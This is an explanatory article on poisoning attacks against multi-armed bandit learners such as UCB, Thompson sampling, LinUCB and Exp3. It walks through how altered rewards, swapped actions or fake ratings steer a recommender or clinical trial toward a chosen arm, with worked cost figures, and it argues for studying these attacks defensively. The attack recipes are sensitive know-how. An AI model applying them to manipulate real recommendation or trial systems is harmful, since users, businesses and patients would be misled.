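# Attacks on bandit learners: why they matter for deployed systems, and the case for studying the worst case

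## Bandit learners and the argument for studying attacks on them

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well that option did, but never how the others would have done. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and can only find out which pays best by playing them. William Thompson proposed a method for the two-machine case in 1933, with clinical trials in mind, where it matters how many patients get the worse drug. Websites now use such methods to pick news stories, advertisements and search results, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) also lists setting prices, choosing radio frequencies and routing computing jobs as applications.

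A bandit learner is an algorithm that learns only from feedback on its own choices, so anyone who can alter that feedback can steer it. Since 2018, researchers have studied how little alteration this takes, and many conclude that bandit learners are not safe to deploy until someone understands the attacks on them.

### How a bandit learner chooses

Suppose an app recommends one restaurant each time someone opens it. Each of the K restaurants is an *arm*. Each opening is a round, and the *horizon*, T, is the total number of rounds. The *reward* is the feedback on the recommended restaurant, say 1 if the user books a table and 0 if not. In the basic version of the problem, each restaurant has a fixed booking rate that the learner does not know, and one user's decision does not affect the next user's.

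The standard yardstick is *regret*, the reward lost by not always picking the best arm:

$$R(T) = T\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

μ* is the booking rate of the best restaurant, and r_t is the reward in round t. An app that keeps recommending a restaurant with a 40% booking rate when another has 60% loses an average of 0.2 bookings per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds. A good learner has *sublinear* regret, meaning that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For the best algorithms, regret grows like the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it.

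To find the best arm, the learner must sometimes try arms that don't currently look best. Suppose the app has recommended restaurant A 1,000 times for 600 bookings, B 1,000 times for 400, and C only five times for two. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses these counts to show the problem with always picking the highest average. The app would recommend A every time and never find out whether C, on which it has almost no data, is better.

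The crudest repair is *epsilon-greedy*. Most of the time it picks the arm with the highest average so far, and with a small probability ε it picks at random:

$$I_t = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i \hat{\mu}_i & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \\ \text{any arm, at random} & \text{with probability } \epsilon \end{cases}$$

I_t is the arm picked in round t and μ̂_i is the average reward from arm i. With ε at 0.1, the app recommends A about 93% of the time and B and C about 3% each. The trials of C are useful, but those of B are mostly wasted because B is already known to be worse than A after a thousand recommendations. Designers often reduce ε over time.

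*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm the benefit of the doubt, and gives more of it to arms with less data:

$$I_t = \arg\max_i \left\{ \hat{\mu}_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} \right\}$$

N_i is the number of times the learner has picked arm i, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are (one half is enough for rewards of 0 or 1). In the example, A scores about 0.73, B about 0.53 and C about 2.25, so the app recommends C. If C's booking rate stays at 40%, the app will recommend C roughly 150 more times before A's score is higher again.

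*Thompson sampling*, the method from 1933, explores by drawing lots. For each arm it draws a plausible booking rate at random, given the record so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw:

$$\tilde{\theta}_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S_i,\ 1+F_i), \qquad I_t = \arg\max_i \tilde{\theta}_i$$

S_i and F_i count the bookings and the failures to book. The beta distribution is a curve over the possible booking rates, wide when there are few records and narrow when there are many. Russo and colleagues calculate that this rule picks A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B practically never. Each figure is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that that arm is the best.

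None of these rules takes any account of who is asking, although a student at noon and a family on Saturday night want different restaurants. In a *contextual* bandit the learner first sees a list of numbers x that describes the user and the options. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, devised the best-known algorithm for this case, *LinUCB*, with Yahoo's front page as their example:

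$$I_t = \arg\max_i \left\{ x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_i + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_i^{-1}x} \right\}$$

The weights θ̂_i come from a regression on the past rewards of arm i, so the first term is the predicted reward for this user. A_i summarises the users to whom the app has already shown restaurant i. The second term measures the uncertainty in the prediction, which is large when the current user is unlike those users, and the constant α sets how much that uncertainty counts. On Yahoo data covering more than 33 million events, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context.

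Under all four rules, past feedback determines which feedback the learner gets next. An arm that looks bad gets few further trials, so the learner collects little genuine data that could correct a false estimate of that arm.

### Where an adversary can stand

In a textbook bandit problem, the learner makes a choice and observes a reward. A deployed system has more steps in between. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that in early 2016 became the default for ordering news stories for logged-in visitors to the MSN homepage. When a visitor arrives, software on the web server picks a story by an epsilon-greedy rule, with ε at 33%, and sends a record of the pick to a log. Any click is reported later and separately, which on MSN means directly from the visitor's browser. A joining service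 waits ten minutes, matches clicks to picks and passes the joined records to the learner. The web servers receive a new model every five minutes, and a copy of the joined data is stored for later experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues worried about accidents in this chain, such as mismatched records. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adds an attacker to designs of the same sort. The attacker acts where the system joins the reward to the chosen arm, or where the joined record travels to the module that updates the learner. Changing the feedback before the learner sees it is called *reward poisoning*. For example, when a user books a table at A, the attacker changes the reward from 1 to 0, and A's average drops. The attacker stands between the environment and the learner and sees both the chosen arm and the true reward. The original setting puts no upper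 limit on the size of a change, though a real app would be unlikely to accept a rating far outside its scale.

In *action poisoning*, which Liu and Lai (2020) introduced in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, the attacker sits between the learner's choice and the environment. Suppose the learner picks restaurant A, but the attacker replaces it with B before the recommendation reaches the user. The user doesn't book B, and the learner records a failure for A. The attacker can choose which restaurant's booking rate generates the reward but cannot set the reward directly, so Liu and Lai judge this attack harder to carry out than reward poisoning. Similar errors can occur without an attacker. MSN's editors sometimes overrode the learner's pick to lock a story in place for breaking news, and if the log doesn't distinguish the pick from the override, the learner gets bad data.

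An attacker can also interfere before the learner makes its choice. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) analyses *context poisoning*, in which the learner sees a false description of the user but the reward depends on the true one. The app picks a restaurant based on the false description, and the real diner decides whether to book. The paper gives the hypothetical example of malicious software on a user's computer that rewrites the browsing history a recommender relies on. In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2021) compare all three kinds of attack and rate context poisoning the hardest to carry out, because the attacker must act before knowing what the learner will pick.

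An attacker can also target the stored log. Some learners train in batches on past records, and an attacker with access to those records can alter many rewards at once before the next training run. Researchers call this an *offline* attack. An *online* attacker has to decide round by round and cannot change earlier decisions.

The earlier positions all require some kind of break-in, but the last does not, because the attacker is one of the users. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out that no adversary can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real diners, but registering fake accounts is easy. *Fake data injection* means adding invented arm-and-reward records to the learner's history without changing the real feedback. This attacker is weaker in that each fake rating must be between one and five stars,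 and account limits or the risk of detection cap the number of fake ratings. But the attacker is also freer, because a fake user can rate any restaurant, regardless of which one the app recommended in that round. The learner treats each fake record like any other, updating the restaurant's average and adding one to both its count and the round counter.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In Liu and Lai's usage, a *white-box* attacker knows the expected reward of every arm for every user, while a *black-box* attacker starts with no information about the arms or the learner's algorithm and has to work from the contexts, picks and rewards it observes. Other papers use the labels differently. For Garcelon and colleagues, a white-box attacker on contexts is one who can compute which arm the learner would pick next. The attacker of Jun and colleagues fits neither description well, since it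 knows whether the learner runs epsilon-greedy or UCB but does not know the booking rates.

The adversary's timing also matters. In the *attack model*, the adversary sees the learner's choice before altering the feedback, while in the *corruption model* it must alter the arms' rewards before the learner chooses. The corruption adversary is weaker, and most early work on robust algorithms assumed it. A guarantee against corruption therefore does not automatically hold against attack, even when papers on both models use the word "adversarial".

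### What counts as success

The attacker usually has a *target arm*, the one that the learner is supposed to end up picking, and the interesting case is a target that is not the best arm. Restaurant B wants the app to recommend it to nearly everybody, although diners prefer A. An attack is *successful* if the learner picks the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, at a cost that is a vanishing share of T:

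$$N_{\text{target}}(T) = T - o(T), \qquad C(T) = o(T)$$

The notation o(T) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible next to T as T grows. The definition of the *attack cost* C depends on the attack. For reward poisoning, it is the total size of the changes to the rewards. For action poisoning, it is the number of rounds in which the attacker swapped the arm. Zeng and colleagues use two measures: the number of fake records, and the sum of the distances between each fake reward and its arm's true average. Both totals must be o(T), and only picks in genuine rounds count towards success. An attack cost of 500 may therefore mean 500 swapped recommendations in one paper and rating changes totalling 500 stars in another.

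The definition concerns only long-run behavior, so attacks that satisfy it can have very different costs over a finite number of rounds. Over a million rounds, a cost that grows like the square root of T might be 1,000, while one that grows like T divided by its logarithm might be 72,000. Both satisfy the definition, but a platform's fraud team would probably notice only the larger one. A theorem that an attack succeeds is most useful when it also gives the rate at which the cost grows and the constants in front of it.

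An attacker may have goals other than promoting a target arm. Jun and colleagues list others: keeping the learner away from an arm, raising its regret, or making it name the wrong arm as best at the end. Achieving the last of these would defeat the purpose of a clinical trial, which is to identify the best treatment. Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to change the recommendations for only one user.

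### The argument, premise by premise

Jun and colleagues begin their paper with the sentence "Designing trustworthy machine learning systems requires understanding how they may be attacked", and add that their findings can help to build defences in the future. Two years later, Liu and Lai called understanding the attacks and designing algorithms that withstand them "essential for the safe applications of this model". In their 2021 paper, Liu and Lai stress that their goal "is not to promote any particular type of poisoning attack" but to understand the risks, and they argue that safe use depends on addressing every possible weakness. Zeng and colleagues have since raised the same concern, noting that bandits increasingly run in "high-stakes, user-facing systems".

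These statements appear in abstracts and introductions, where nobody has to spell out every step. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. *Bandit learners make choices that matter.* Jun and colleagues mention news, advertisements, search results, medical treatment and programmes that promote users' well-being. Russo and colleagues name Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe as users of Thompson sampling alone. The stakes vary a great deal within such lists. Someone who steers a clinical trial could send most patients to one treatment, or lead the researchers to a wrong verdict on whether it works; someone who steers the restaurant app spoils some dinners and takes trade away from A. The evidence that bears on this premise is the record of deployment: what companies and trial designers actually run, and how much hangs on each choice. No theorem can help here.

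2. *Their feedback passes through channels that other people can touch.* Liu and Lai picture an adversary who intercepts data packets as they travel between the parts of a distributed system. Zeng and colleagues find that much control unrealistic and grant the attacker only fake accounts. So the premise comes in a weaker form, on which outsiders can add to the feedback, and a stronger one, on which they can rewrite it or swap the learner's picks. Descriptions of real systems, such as the one of the Decision Service, bear on both, and so do incidents in which somebody did get at the data.

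3. *Some of those people gain by steering the learner.* The restaurant that attacks a recommender to win more exposure is an example from Liu and Lai. Garcelon and colleagues suggest an unscrupulous ad publisher who raises its own revenue at the advertisers' expense, and a seller who wants to thwart a competitor's campaign. Jun and colleagues add a political case, in which users of one persuasion always see articles chosen to reinforce or convert their opinion. All of these are thought experiments. What would support them is observation of live platforms: manipulation that somebody caught, and traced to a person with a motive.

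4. *Small changes can have large effects.* The reason lies in the learner's own efficiency. Once the target looks best, a learner with sublinear regret seldom goes back to the other arms, and a reward-poisoning attacker has to interfere only on those rare occasions. Theorems are the natural evidence, because they state how the cost grows with T for a given algorithm and a given attacker. Simulations show how large the cost is over some definite number of rounds. Neither can tell whether anyone in the attacker's assumed position exists.

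5. *Defences built without knowing the worst attack leave gaps.* Liu and Lai argue from a case. Algorithms that withstood altered rewards already existed in 2020, but their guarantees did not carry over to an attacker who swaps arms, so the two researchers designed a new algorithm for that purpose. Theorems about robust algorithms bear on this premise, and so do experiments that set a defence against an attack its designers had not planned for. The two possible outcomes of such an experiment are not equally informative. One attack that gets through proves a gap, while a defence that survives ten known attacks may still fall to the eleventh.

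6. *So researchers should study the worst case before anyone deploys the learner.* This is the conclusion, and it takes more than the five premises to reach it. It also needs the judgement that the worst case deserves the effort more than the likely case does, and that publishing attacks helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The disclaimer of Liu and Lai speaks to the second worry, if briefly. And the word "before" asks for more than their own wording, which makes such study a condition of safe use and names no date; MSN had been running a bandit in production for two years when the first of these papers on attacks came out. The evidence that bears on the conclusion is of a different sort from theorems and simulations: what practitioners say they fear and prepare for, and whether research on attacks has changed the systems that engineers build.

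## Theorems on reward poisoning: how little an attacker needs

An attacker who wants the app to recommend restaurant B can raise B's rewards or lower the other restaurants' rewards. Lowering the others' rewards requires far less tampering, because the attacker has to act only when the app recommends one of them, and the app seldom goes back to restaurants that look worse. An attacker who raises B's rewards has to act whenever the app recommends B, which is almost always if the attack works.

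Write † for the target arm and N_i(T) for the number of times the learner picks arm i in T rounds. An attack that lowers rewards then costs

$$C(T)=\sum_{i\neq\dagger} N_i(T)\times(\text{average cut per pick of arm } i)$$

A learner with logarithmic regret picks each arm that looks inferior only about log T times. If the attacker lowers those arms' rewards by a fixed amount per pick, the total change grows like log T. Raising the target's reward by a fixed amount per pick requires a total change of nearly T times that amount, because the learner picks the target nearly T times. Jun and colleagues dismissed raising the target for this reason in a 2018 footnote, and most later work on live attacks also lowers the other arms. The best choice can differ in other settings. Zeng, Poon and colleagues proved in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) that an attacker who can only add valid records before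 the learner starts must sometimes devote part of its effort to the target.

### If the attacker knows the true means

Jun and colleagues start with an attacker who knows every arm's true mean, which they call the *oracle attack*. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough to put that arm's mean below the target's by a margin ξ:

$$\alpha_t = \max\{\mu_i-\mu_\dagger+\xi,\ 0\}\quad\text{if the learner picks } i\neq\dagger,\qquad \alpha_t=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

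α_t is the amount subtracted in round t. The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means, in which the target really is the best arm. Its regret guarantee holds for that altered problem as it would for any other. Each pick of another arm loses at least ξ there, and the total loss is at most some constant c times log T, so

$$\xi\sum_{i\neq\dagger}N_i(T)\ \le\ c\log T$$

The learner can therefore pick the other arms only about log T times in total, and the attacker alters the reward by a fixed amount each time. The argument assumes nothing about the learner except its regret guarantee, so it covers every algorithm with logarithmic regret.

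A cruder attacker might subtract the same amount A from the reward of every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues proved that this *constant attack* succeeds if A is larger than the biggest gap between the target and a better arm, and fails if A is smaller. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6, the target has 0.5, and the attacker subtracts 0.05. The best arm still looks better, at 0.55, so the learner keeps picking it. After a million rounds the attacker has subtracted about 50,000 units of reward without changing which arm the learner prefers. The attacker doesn't know the gap, so it needs an upper bound on it to be sure the attack will work.

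### A worked example

Suppose the same two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, the noise σ is 0.1 and T is 1,000,000. The learner runs UCB, and the attacker's target is the second arm. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from every reward of the first arm, which lowers its average to 0.4.

UCB picks the arm with the highest sum of average and exploration bonus. The target's bonus soon becomes negligible, because the learner picks the target so often. The first arm's average is now 0.1 too low, so the learner picks it only while its bonus makes up the difference:

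$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N_1}}\ \ge\ 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_1\ \le\ \frac{9\sigma^2\ln T}{0.1^2}=\frac{9\times0.01\times13.8}{0.01}\approx 124$$

The attacker lowers the better arm's reward by 0.2 each of the 124 times the learner picks it, for a total change of about 25. The learner picks the worse arm in the remaining 999,876 rounds and loses 0.1 each time, or about 100,000 in total. The attack swaps which arm looks better and keeps the gap the same, so without it the learner would pick the worse arm about 124 times and lose about 12. Raising the worse arm's average reward from 0.5 to 0.7 would have left the same gap of 0.1 but required a total change of about 200,000.

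A longer horizon makes the comparison worse for the learner. In a billion rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of about 37 units, and the learner loses about 100 million.

Noise matters more. If the rewards are restaurant bookings, each 0 or 1, then σ is one half, and the learner needs 25 times as many trials before it stops going back to the first arm. The attacker can't subtract 0.2 from a booking, but can lower a booking rate from 60% to 40% by erasing one booking in three. Over a million recommendations, the attacker erases about 620 bookings, and the better restaurant loses about 100,000 that diners would otherwise have made.

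### Estimating the means during the attack

A real attacker doesn't know the means, but it can keep its own averages of the genuine rewards. The main theorems of Jun and colleagues are about this attacker. They use an error margin for an average of N rewards:

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the genuine averages of all K arms stay within this margin, β, of their true means in every round. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker cuts the reward just enough to bring that arm's recorded average down to the target's average minus 2β. The gap must be twice the margin because the target's average may be β too high at that point and later drift to β too low, and the other arm must stay behind even then.

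Suppose the target's average is 0.5 and twice the margin is 0.1, so the ceiling for the other arm is 0.4. The other arm has four records, already altered, that average 0.4. Its fifth reward is 0.65. To keep the average of all five at 0.4, the attacker subtracts 0.25, so the learner sees 0.4. If the fifth reward had been 0.3, the attacker would have left it alone.

Against epsilon-greedy, this rule makes the learner pick the target in every round in which it doesn't explore. The attacker has no influence on the random exploration. If the exploration probability shrinks like 1/t, as textbooks recommend, each arm gets a number of random trials that grows like log T. The attacker pays roughly the gap each time, plus a smaller term for the noise:

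$$C(T)=O\Big(\sum_{i}\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Big)$$

Δ_i is the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. The formula omits log log T factors.

This result depends on ε shrinking over time. The Decision Service on MSN kept ε at 33%. If ε were fixed at that level in the two-arm example, random exploration alone would pick the first arm about 165,000 times in a million rounds. The attacker would have to cancel a lead of 0.1 each time, changing rewards by a total of at least 16,500 units instead of 25, and the target arm could still get no more than about five sixths of the picks.

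UCB needs a slightly stronger attack, because its bonus can bring an arm back even when the arm's average is lower. The attacker adds an extra margin Δ₀ of its own choosing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then picks arms other than the target at most

$$(K-1)\Big(2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T\Big)$$

times. With Δ₀ at 0.1, this gives 126 picks in the worked example, almost the same as for the attacker who knows the means. The theorem's bound on the cost comes to about 50 units at 95% confidence, against 25 for the informed attacker. Not knowing the means therefore at most doubles the price in this case. In a simulation with these settings, the attack cost 23.6.

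### Fewer and larger changes

In the worked example the attacker chose to subtract 0.2. Larger cuts turn out to be cheaper, because UCB's return visits become rarer faster than the cuts grow:

| Cut per reward | Picks of the better arm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 497 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 124 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

To stop the learner from going back to an arm after n picks, the attacker has to push the arm's average below the target's by the size of the bonus at that point. The total cost is then roughly

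$$n\Big(\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}\Big)=n\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T}$$

which is smallest when n is 1. This calculation comes from Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*. UCB begins by trying every arm once. An attacker who knows T can make one large cut to each rival's first reward and then leave, and with high probability the learner will never pick those arms again. The cost grows like the square root of log T. Jun and colleagues had already found this rate for a known horizon and left open whether an attacker could match it without knowing T.

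Zuo showed that it can. The attacker increases the gap exponentially with each return visit, so the learner makes only about log log T visits in T rounds. The final version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), extends the attack to Thompson sampling, with a total change to the rewards of the same order.

Zuo also proved lower bounds, which Jun and colleagues had listed as future work. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, no attacker can succeed with a budget that grows more slowly than the square root of log T. The upper and lower bounds match except for factors of log log T, so the growth rate is essentially settled. The constants are loose, though. The lower bound for UCB is Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, which is negative in the worked example and so doesn't exclude any budget there.

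Epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration is harder to attack than UCB, and Zuo proved that the total change to the rewards must grow at least like log T. A bad enough reward record can keep UCB away from an arm for the whole horizon, but epsilon-greedy keeps returning to the arm at random, and the attacker has to cancel the genuine reward each time.

The attacks that need the smallest budgets depend on changes of unlimited size. In the example, the single cut of 1.2 turns a first reward of about 0.6 into about −0.6. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied attackers who must keep every reward between 0 and 1. They proved that UCB then picks every arm at least log(T/2) times once T is large enough, whatever rewards it receives. Over a million rounds, that means at least 13 picks of each arm. An attacker whose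 budget grows more slowly than log T therefore cannot cause regret proportional to T. A budget of order log T is enough if the attacker replaces every reward from the other arms with zero. This attack requires no estimates, but it needs a large budget when the target's mean is close to zero. So when rewards must stay within a fixed range, the rate of Jun and colleagues is about as good as an attacker can achieve against UCB.

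### Learners that the attacker doesn't know

Jun and colleagues and Zuo designed each attack for a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proposed one attack for all of them, called ACE. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker subtracts its current estimate of the gap plus the error margins of both arms. For any learner with logarithmic regret, their theorem gives a cost of order

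$$\sum_{i\neq\dagger}\big(\Delta_i+4\beta(1)\big)\log T$$

β(1) is the error margin after a single observation. In the worked example 4β(1) is about 1.25 at 95% confidence, more than ten times the gap itself, so the guarantee is much weaker than the one for an attacker who knows that the learner runs UCB. Liu and Shroff concluded that no learner with good regret is immune to this kind of attack.

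In 2020, Garcelon and colleagues found a gap in the proof of that conclusion. The proof relies on a regret guarantee for problems with fixed mean rewards. ACE's cuts change as its estimates improve, so the mean rewards the learner sees also change, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Their own attack avoids the difficulty by replacing every reward from the other arms with random noise around zero, so the altered problem has fixed means. If all true mean rewards are positive and at most 1, the target arm looks best, and the attack succeeds against any learner with sublinear regret using total corruption that is a vanishing share of T. Liu and Shroff's broad conclusion therefore still holds under this extra assumption.

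Garcelon and colleagues proved this for linear contextual bandits, where the attacker has to make B look best to every user. The attacker replaces the genuine rewards for every other restaurant with noise around zero, so the regression for each one learns weights near zero and predicts a poor result for every user. Against LinUCB, the number of picks outside the target set grows at most like the square of log T. A version of the attack tailored to LinUCB works without a limit on the rewards and changes them by a total of order log T.

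They also proved a result for context poisoning, in which the attacker multiplies all the numbers in the user's description by a constant whenever LinUCB is about to pick an arm other than the target. LinUCB then receives a large input with an ordinary reward, and so underestimates the arm's weights. The total change to the descriptions grows at most like the cube of log T. The conditions are much stricter here. The attacker must predict the learner's next pick and know a lower bound on the target's reward, and the descriptions must be small enough to enlarge without exceeding the learner's limits. The proof doesn't cover learners that choose at random, such as Thompson sampling.

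### Learners built for changing rewards

*Exp3* is the best-known bandit algorithm that doesn't assume fixed means. It keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it after every reward. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance, even a malicious one, and compares the learner with the best single arm over the whole sequence.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, showed that this guarantee also helps the attacker. Suppose the target arm's reward is always at least some constant ρ, and the attacker sets every other arm's reward to zero. The target is then the best single arm in the sequence the learner sees, so each pick of another arm adds at least ρ to the learner's regret. That regret is at most of order T^a, where a is one half for Exp3. The learner therefore picks other arms at most about T^a/ρ times,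 and the attacker's total change to the rewards is no larger than that.

This attack requires almost no knowledge of the learner, and every altered reward stays on the reward scale. It takes more corruption than an attack on UCB, on the order of the square root of T rather than log T. Over a million rounds, the square root of T is 1,000 and log T is 14. Ma and Zhou proved that an attack meant to work against every learner with regret of order T^a needs corruption of at least order T^a. A learner with a better regret rate can be attacked with less corruption.

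A target whose reward is often zero is harder to promote, because the attacker cannot push the other arms' rewards below zero. Ma and Zhou's attacker therefore raises the target's reward slightly whenever the learner picks it. With the other arms at zero, a small lead is enough, and it can shrink over time. Against Exp3, the lead is about 0.03 by the millionth round. Over T rounds, the total change to the rewards grows like T to the power of three quarters, so the average change per round tends to zero even though the attacker may act in nearly every round.

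Ma and Zhou also give a reason not to rely on regret as the measure of safety. If one arm pays 0.001 in every round and the other pays nothing, a learner that always picks the worse arm has a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds. That is the square root of the number of rounds, which is within the kind of guarantee that Exp3 offers. A defence could therefore keep regret low under attack and still let the attacker decide every recommendation.

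### Standing access and the order of events

In the worked example the attacker changes only 124 rewards. But it doesn't know in advance when the learner will go back to the better arm, so it has to watch all million rounds and be able to change the reward in any of them. The theorems count only the changes to the rewards, and leave out whatever it takes to gain and keep that access. Garcelon and colleagues doubt that many attackers could get it, because authentication and encryption usually protect the channels involved.

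Zuo's attack with a known horizon needs access only at the start, while the learner tries each arm for the first time, but it requires changes to the rewards that are too large for any rating scale. An attacker confined to a scale has to keep altering rewards, because UCB keeps retrying every arm.

These theorems on reward poisoning also use the attack model. In the corruption model, the attacker acts before the learner chooses, so it would have to lower the first arm's reward in every round. Early work on corruption measures an attack by adding up the largest change the attacker prepares in each round, whether or not the learner picks that arm. By that measure, the attack in the example totals 200,000 instead of 25. Liu and Shroff attribute to this difference the fact that work on corruption produced robust algorithms while work on attacks showed that existing algorithms were vulnerable.

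None of these theorems covers a learner that checks for tampering. Garcelon and colleagues consider their zero-mean attack hard to detect without prior knowledge, because very low rewards are normal in advertising. Reward cuts that change over time are easier to notice, because a platform with older data can compare an arm's new average with its old one.

### When lowering one arm raises another

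The theorems up to 2023 suggest that an attacker with enough access can choose any target, or at least any target with a positive reward. This holds when the learner estimates each arm separately, but it can fail when the learner uses one shared set of weights for all arms, so that data about one arm changes the predictions for others.

Suppose a shared linear model predicts bookings from a restaurant's price and distance, and restaurant B lies exactly halfway between A and C on both. The prediction for B is always the average of the predictions for A and C, so it can never exceed both. If the attacker lowers A's rewards while the genuine rewards keep B's prediction fixed, the prediction for C goes up.

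Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this into an exact test. Let x_i be the features of arm i, θ the true weights and θ′ the weights that the attacker wants the learner to believe. The attacker looks for the largest margin ξ that satisfies

$$x_\dagger^{\top}\theta'=x_\dagger^{\top}\theta,\qquad x_\dagger^{\top}\theta'\ \ge\ x_i^{\top}\theta'+\xi\quad\text{for every } i\neq\dagger$$

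with a limit on the size of θ′. The first condition leaves the target's reward unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner picks it. The second makes the target the best arm. If the largest possible margin is positive, an attack succeeds at a vanishing share of T against any learner with sublinear regret. If it isn't, some standard learners with no defences at all can be forced onto the target only at a cost that grows in proportion to T. Restaurant B fails the test, since its margin can't exceed zero.

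The 2026 theorem covers a broader setting than bandits, in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. For a single step, it reduces to a condition that researchers established for linear bandits in 2022. The plain bandit in the worked example always meets the condition if the attacker may lower rewards without limit, because the learner keeps a separate average for each arm, and lowering one arm's rewards doesn't change the other averages.

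## Theorems on action poisoning and the targets it cannot reach

When an attacker swaps the restaurant the learner picked for another, the learner still credits the user's response to its original pick. Each swap therefore moves the original pick's average rating towards the replacement's. This attacker can make a restaurant look only as bad as some other restaurant, while an attacker who changes rewards can make it look as bad as the rating scale allows.

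Liu and Lai, in *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the conference version of their 2020 work, point out that a swap amounts to replacing the reward with a random draw from another arm's rewards. After many picks, the learner's average for arm i is therefore close to

$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{s:\,I_s=i}\mu_{I_s^0}$$

I_s is the arm the learner picked in round s, and I_s⁰ is the arm the attacker replaced it with (or the same arm, if the attacker did nothing). This average of true means always lies between the means of the worst and best arms. The attacker can estimate every mean correctly because it sees which arm produced each reward. The learner can't, because it attributes some rewards to the wrong arm.

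### Redirecting the learner to the worst arm

Liu and Lai also describe an oracle attack, for an attacker who knows each arm's mean reward. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces it with the worst arm. Every arm except the target then appears to have the worst arm's mean reward, so the target looks best. As with the oracle attack on rewards, the attacker needs to act only about log T times if the learner has logarithmic regret.

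Suppose A has a mean reward of 0.6, B has 0.5 and C has 0.3. The noise σ is 0.1, the learner runs UCB for 1,000,000 rounds, and the attacker wants it to pick B. The attacker replaces every pick of A with C, so A's average settles at 0.3, which is 0.2 below B's. UCB goes back to A only while A's exploration bonus makes up that difference:

$$N_A\ \le\ \frac{9\sigma^2\ln T}{(0.5-0.3)^2}=\frac{9\times0.01\times13.8}{0.04}\approx 31$$

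The learner also picks C about 31 times, but the attacker can leave those picks alone because C really is the worst arm. So 31 swaps are enough to make the learner pick B in more than 999,900 rounds, at a loss of about 100,000 compared with always picking A.

On average, each swap has the same effect as subtracting 0.3 from A's reward. A reward-poisoning attacker could act less often by making larger cuts, but an attacker who swaps arms can't, because no restaurant is worse than C. The number of swaps needed depends on how far the target is above the worst arm, which the attacker can't change. A very bad restaurant on the list greatly reduces that number. If C's mean were 0.45, the attack would take nearly 500 swaps, and if it were 0.49, more than 10,000.

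### Finding the worst arm during the attack

Liu and Lai consider the oracle attack impractical, because a real attacker would not know which arm is worst. Their own attack finds out along the way. When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker replaces it with

$$I_t^0=\arg\min_i\left\{\hat\mu_i^0-\beta(N_i^0)\right\}$$

Here μ̂_i⁰ is the attacker's own average reward for arm i, N_i⁰ is the number of rewards in that average, and β is the same error margin that Jun and colleagues used for reward poisoning. The attacker reverses UCB's rule and picks the arm whose mean reward could plausibly be the lowest.

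Some early swaps go to the wrong arm. With high probability, the number of swaps that go to an arm j other than the worst is at most

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta_j^2}\log\frac{\pi^2KT^2}{3\delta}$$

where Δ_j is now the amount by which arm j's mean exceeds the worst arm's. In the example, this allows about 30 swaps to A and 67 to B before the attacker settles on C. The misdirected swaps put some good rewards into the records of the other arms, and the learner goes back to those arms more often as a result. The theorem's bound on the total cost comes to about 690 swaps at 95% confidence, compared with 31 for the attacker who knows the means. It still grows like log T.

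The bound also grows at least as fast as the square of K, so it is a weak guarantee for a platform with thousands of options. It covers only UCB, whereas the oracle attack works against any learner with sublinear regret. *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to learners that choose from a continuous range, such as prices.

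### Why the worst arm is expensive to promote

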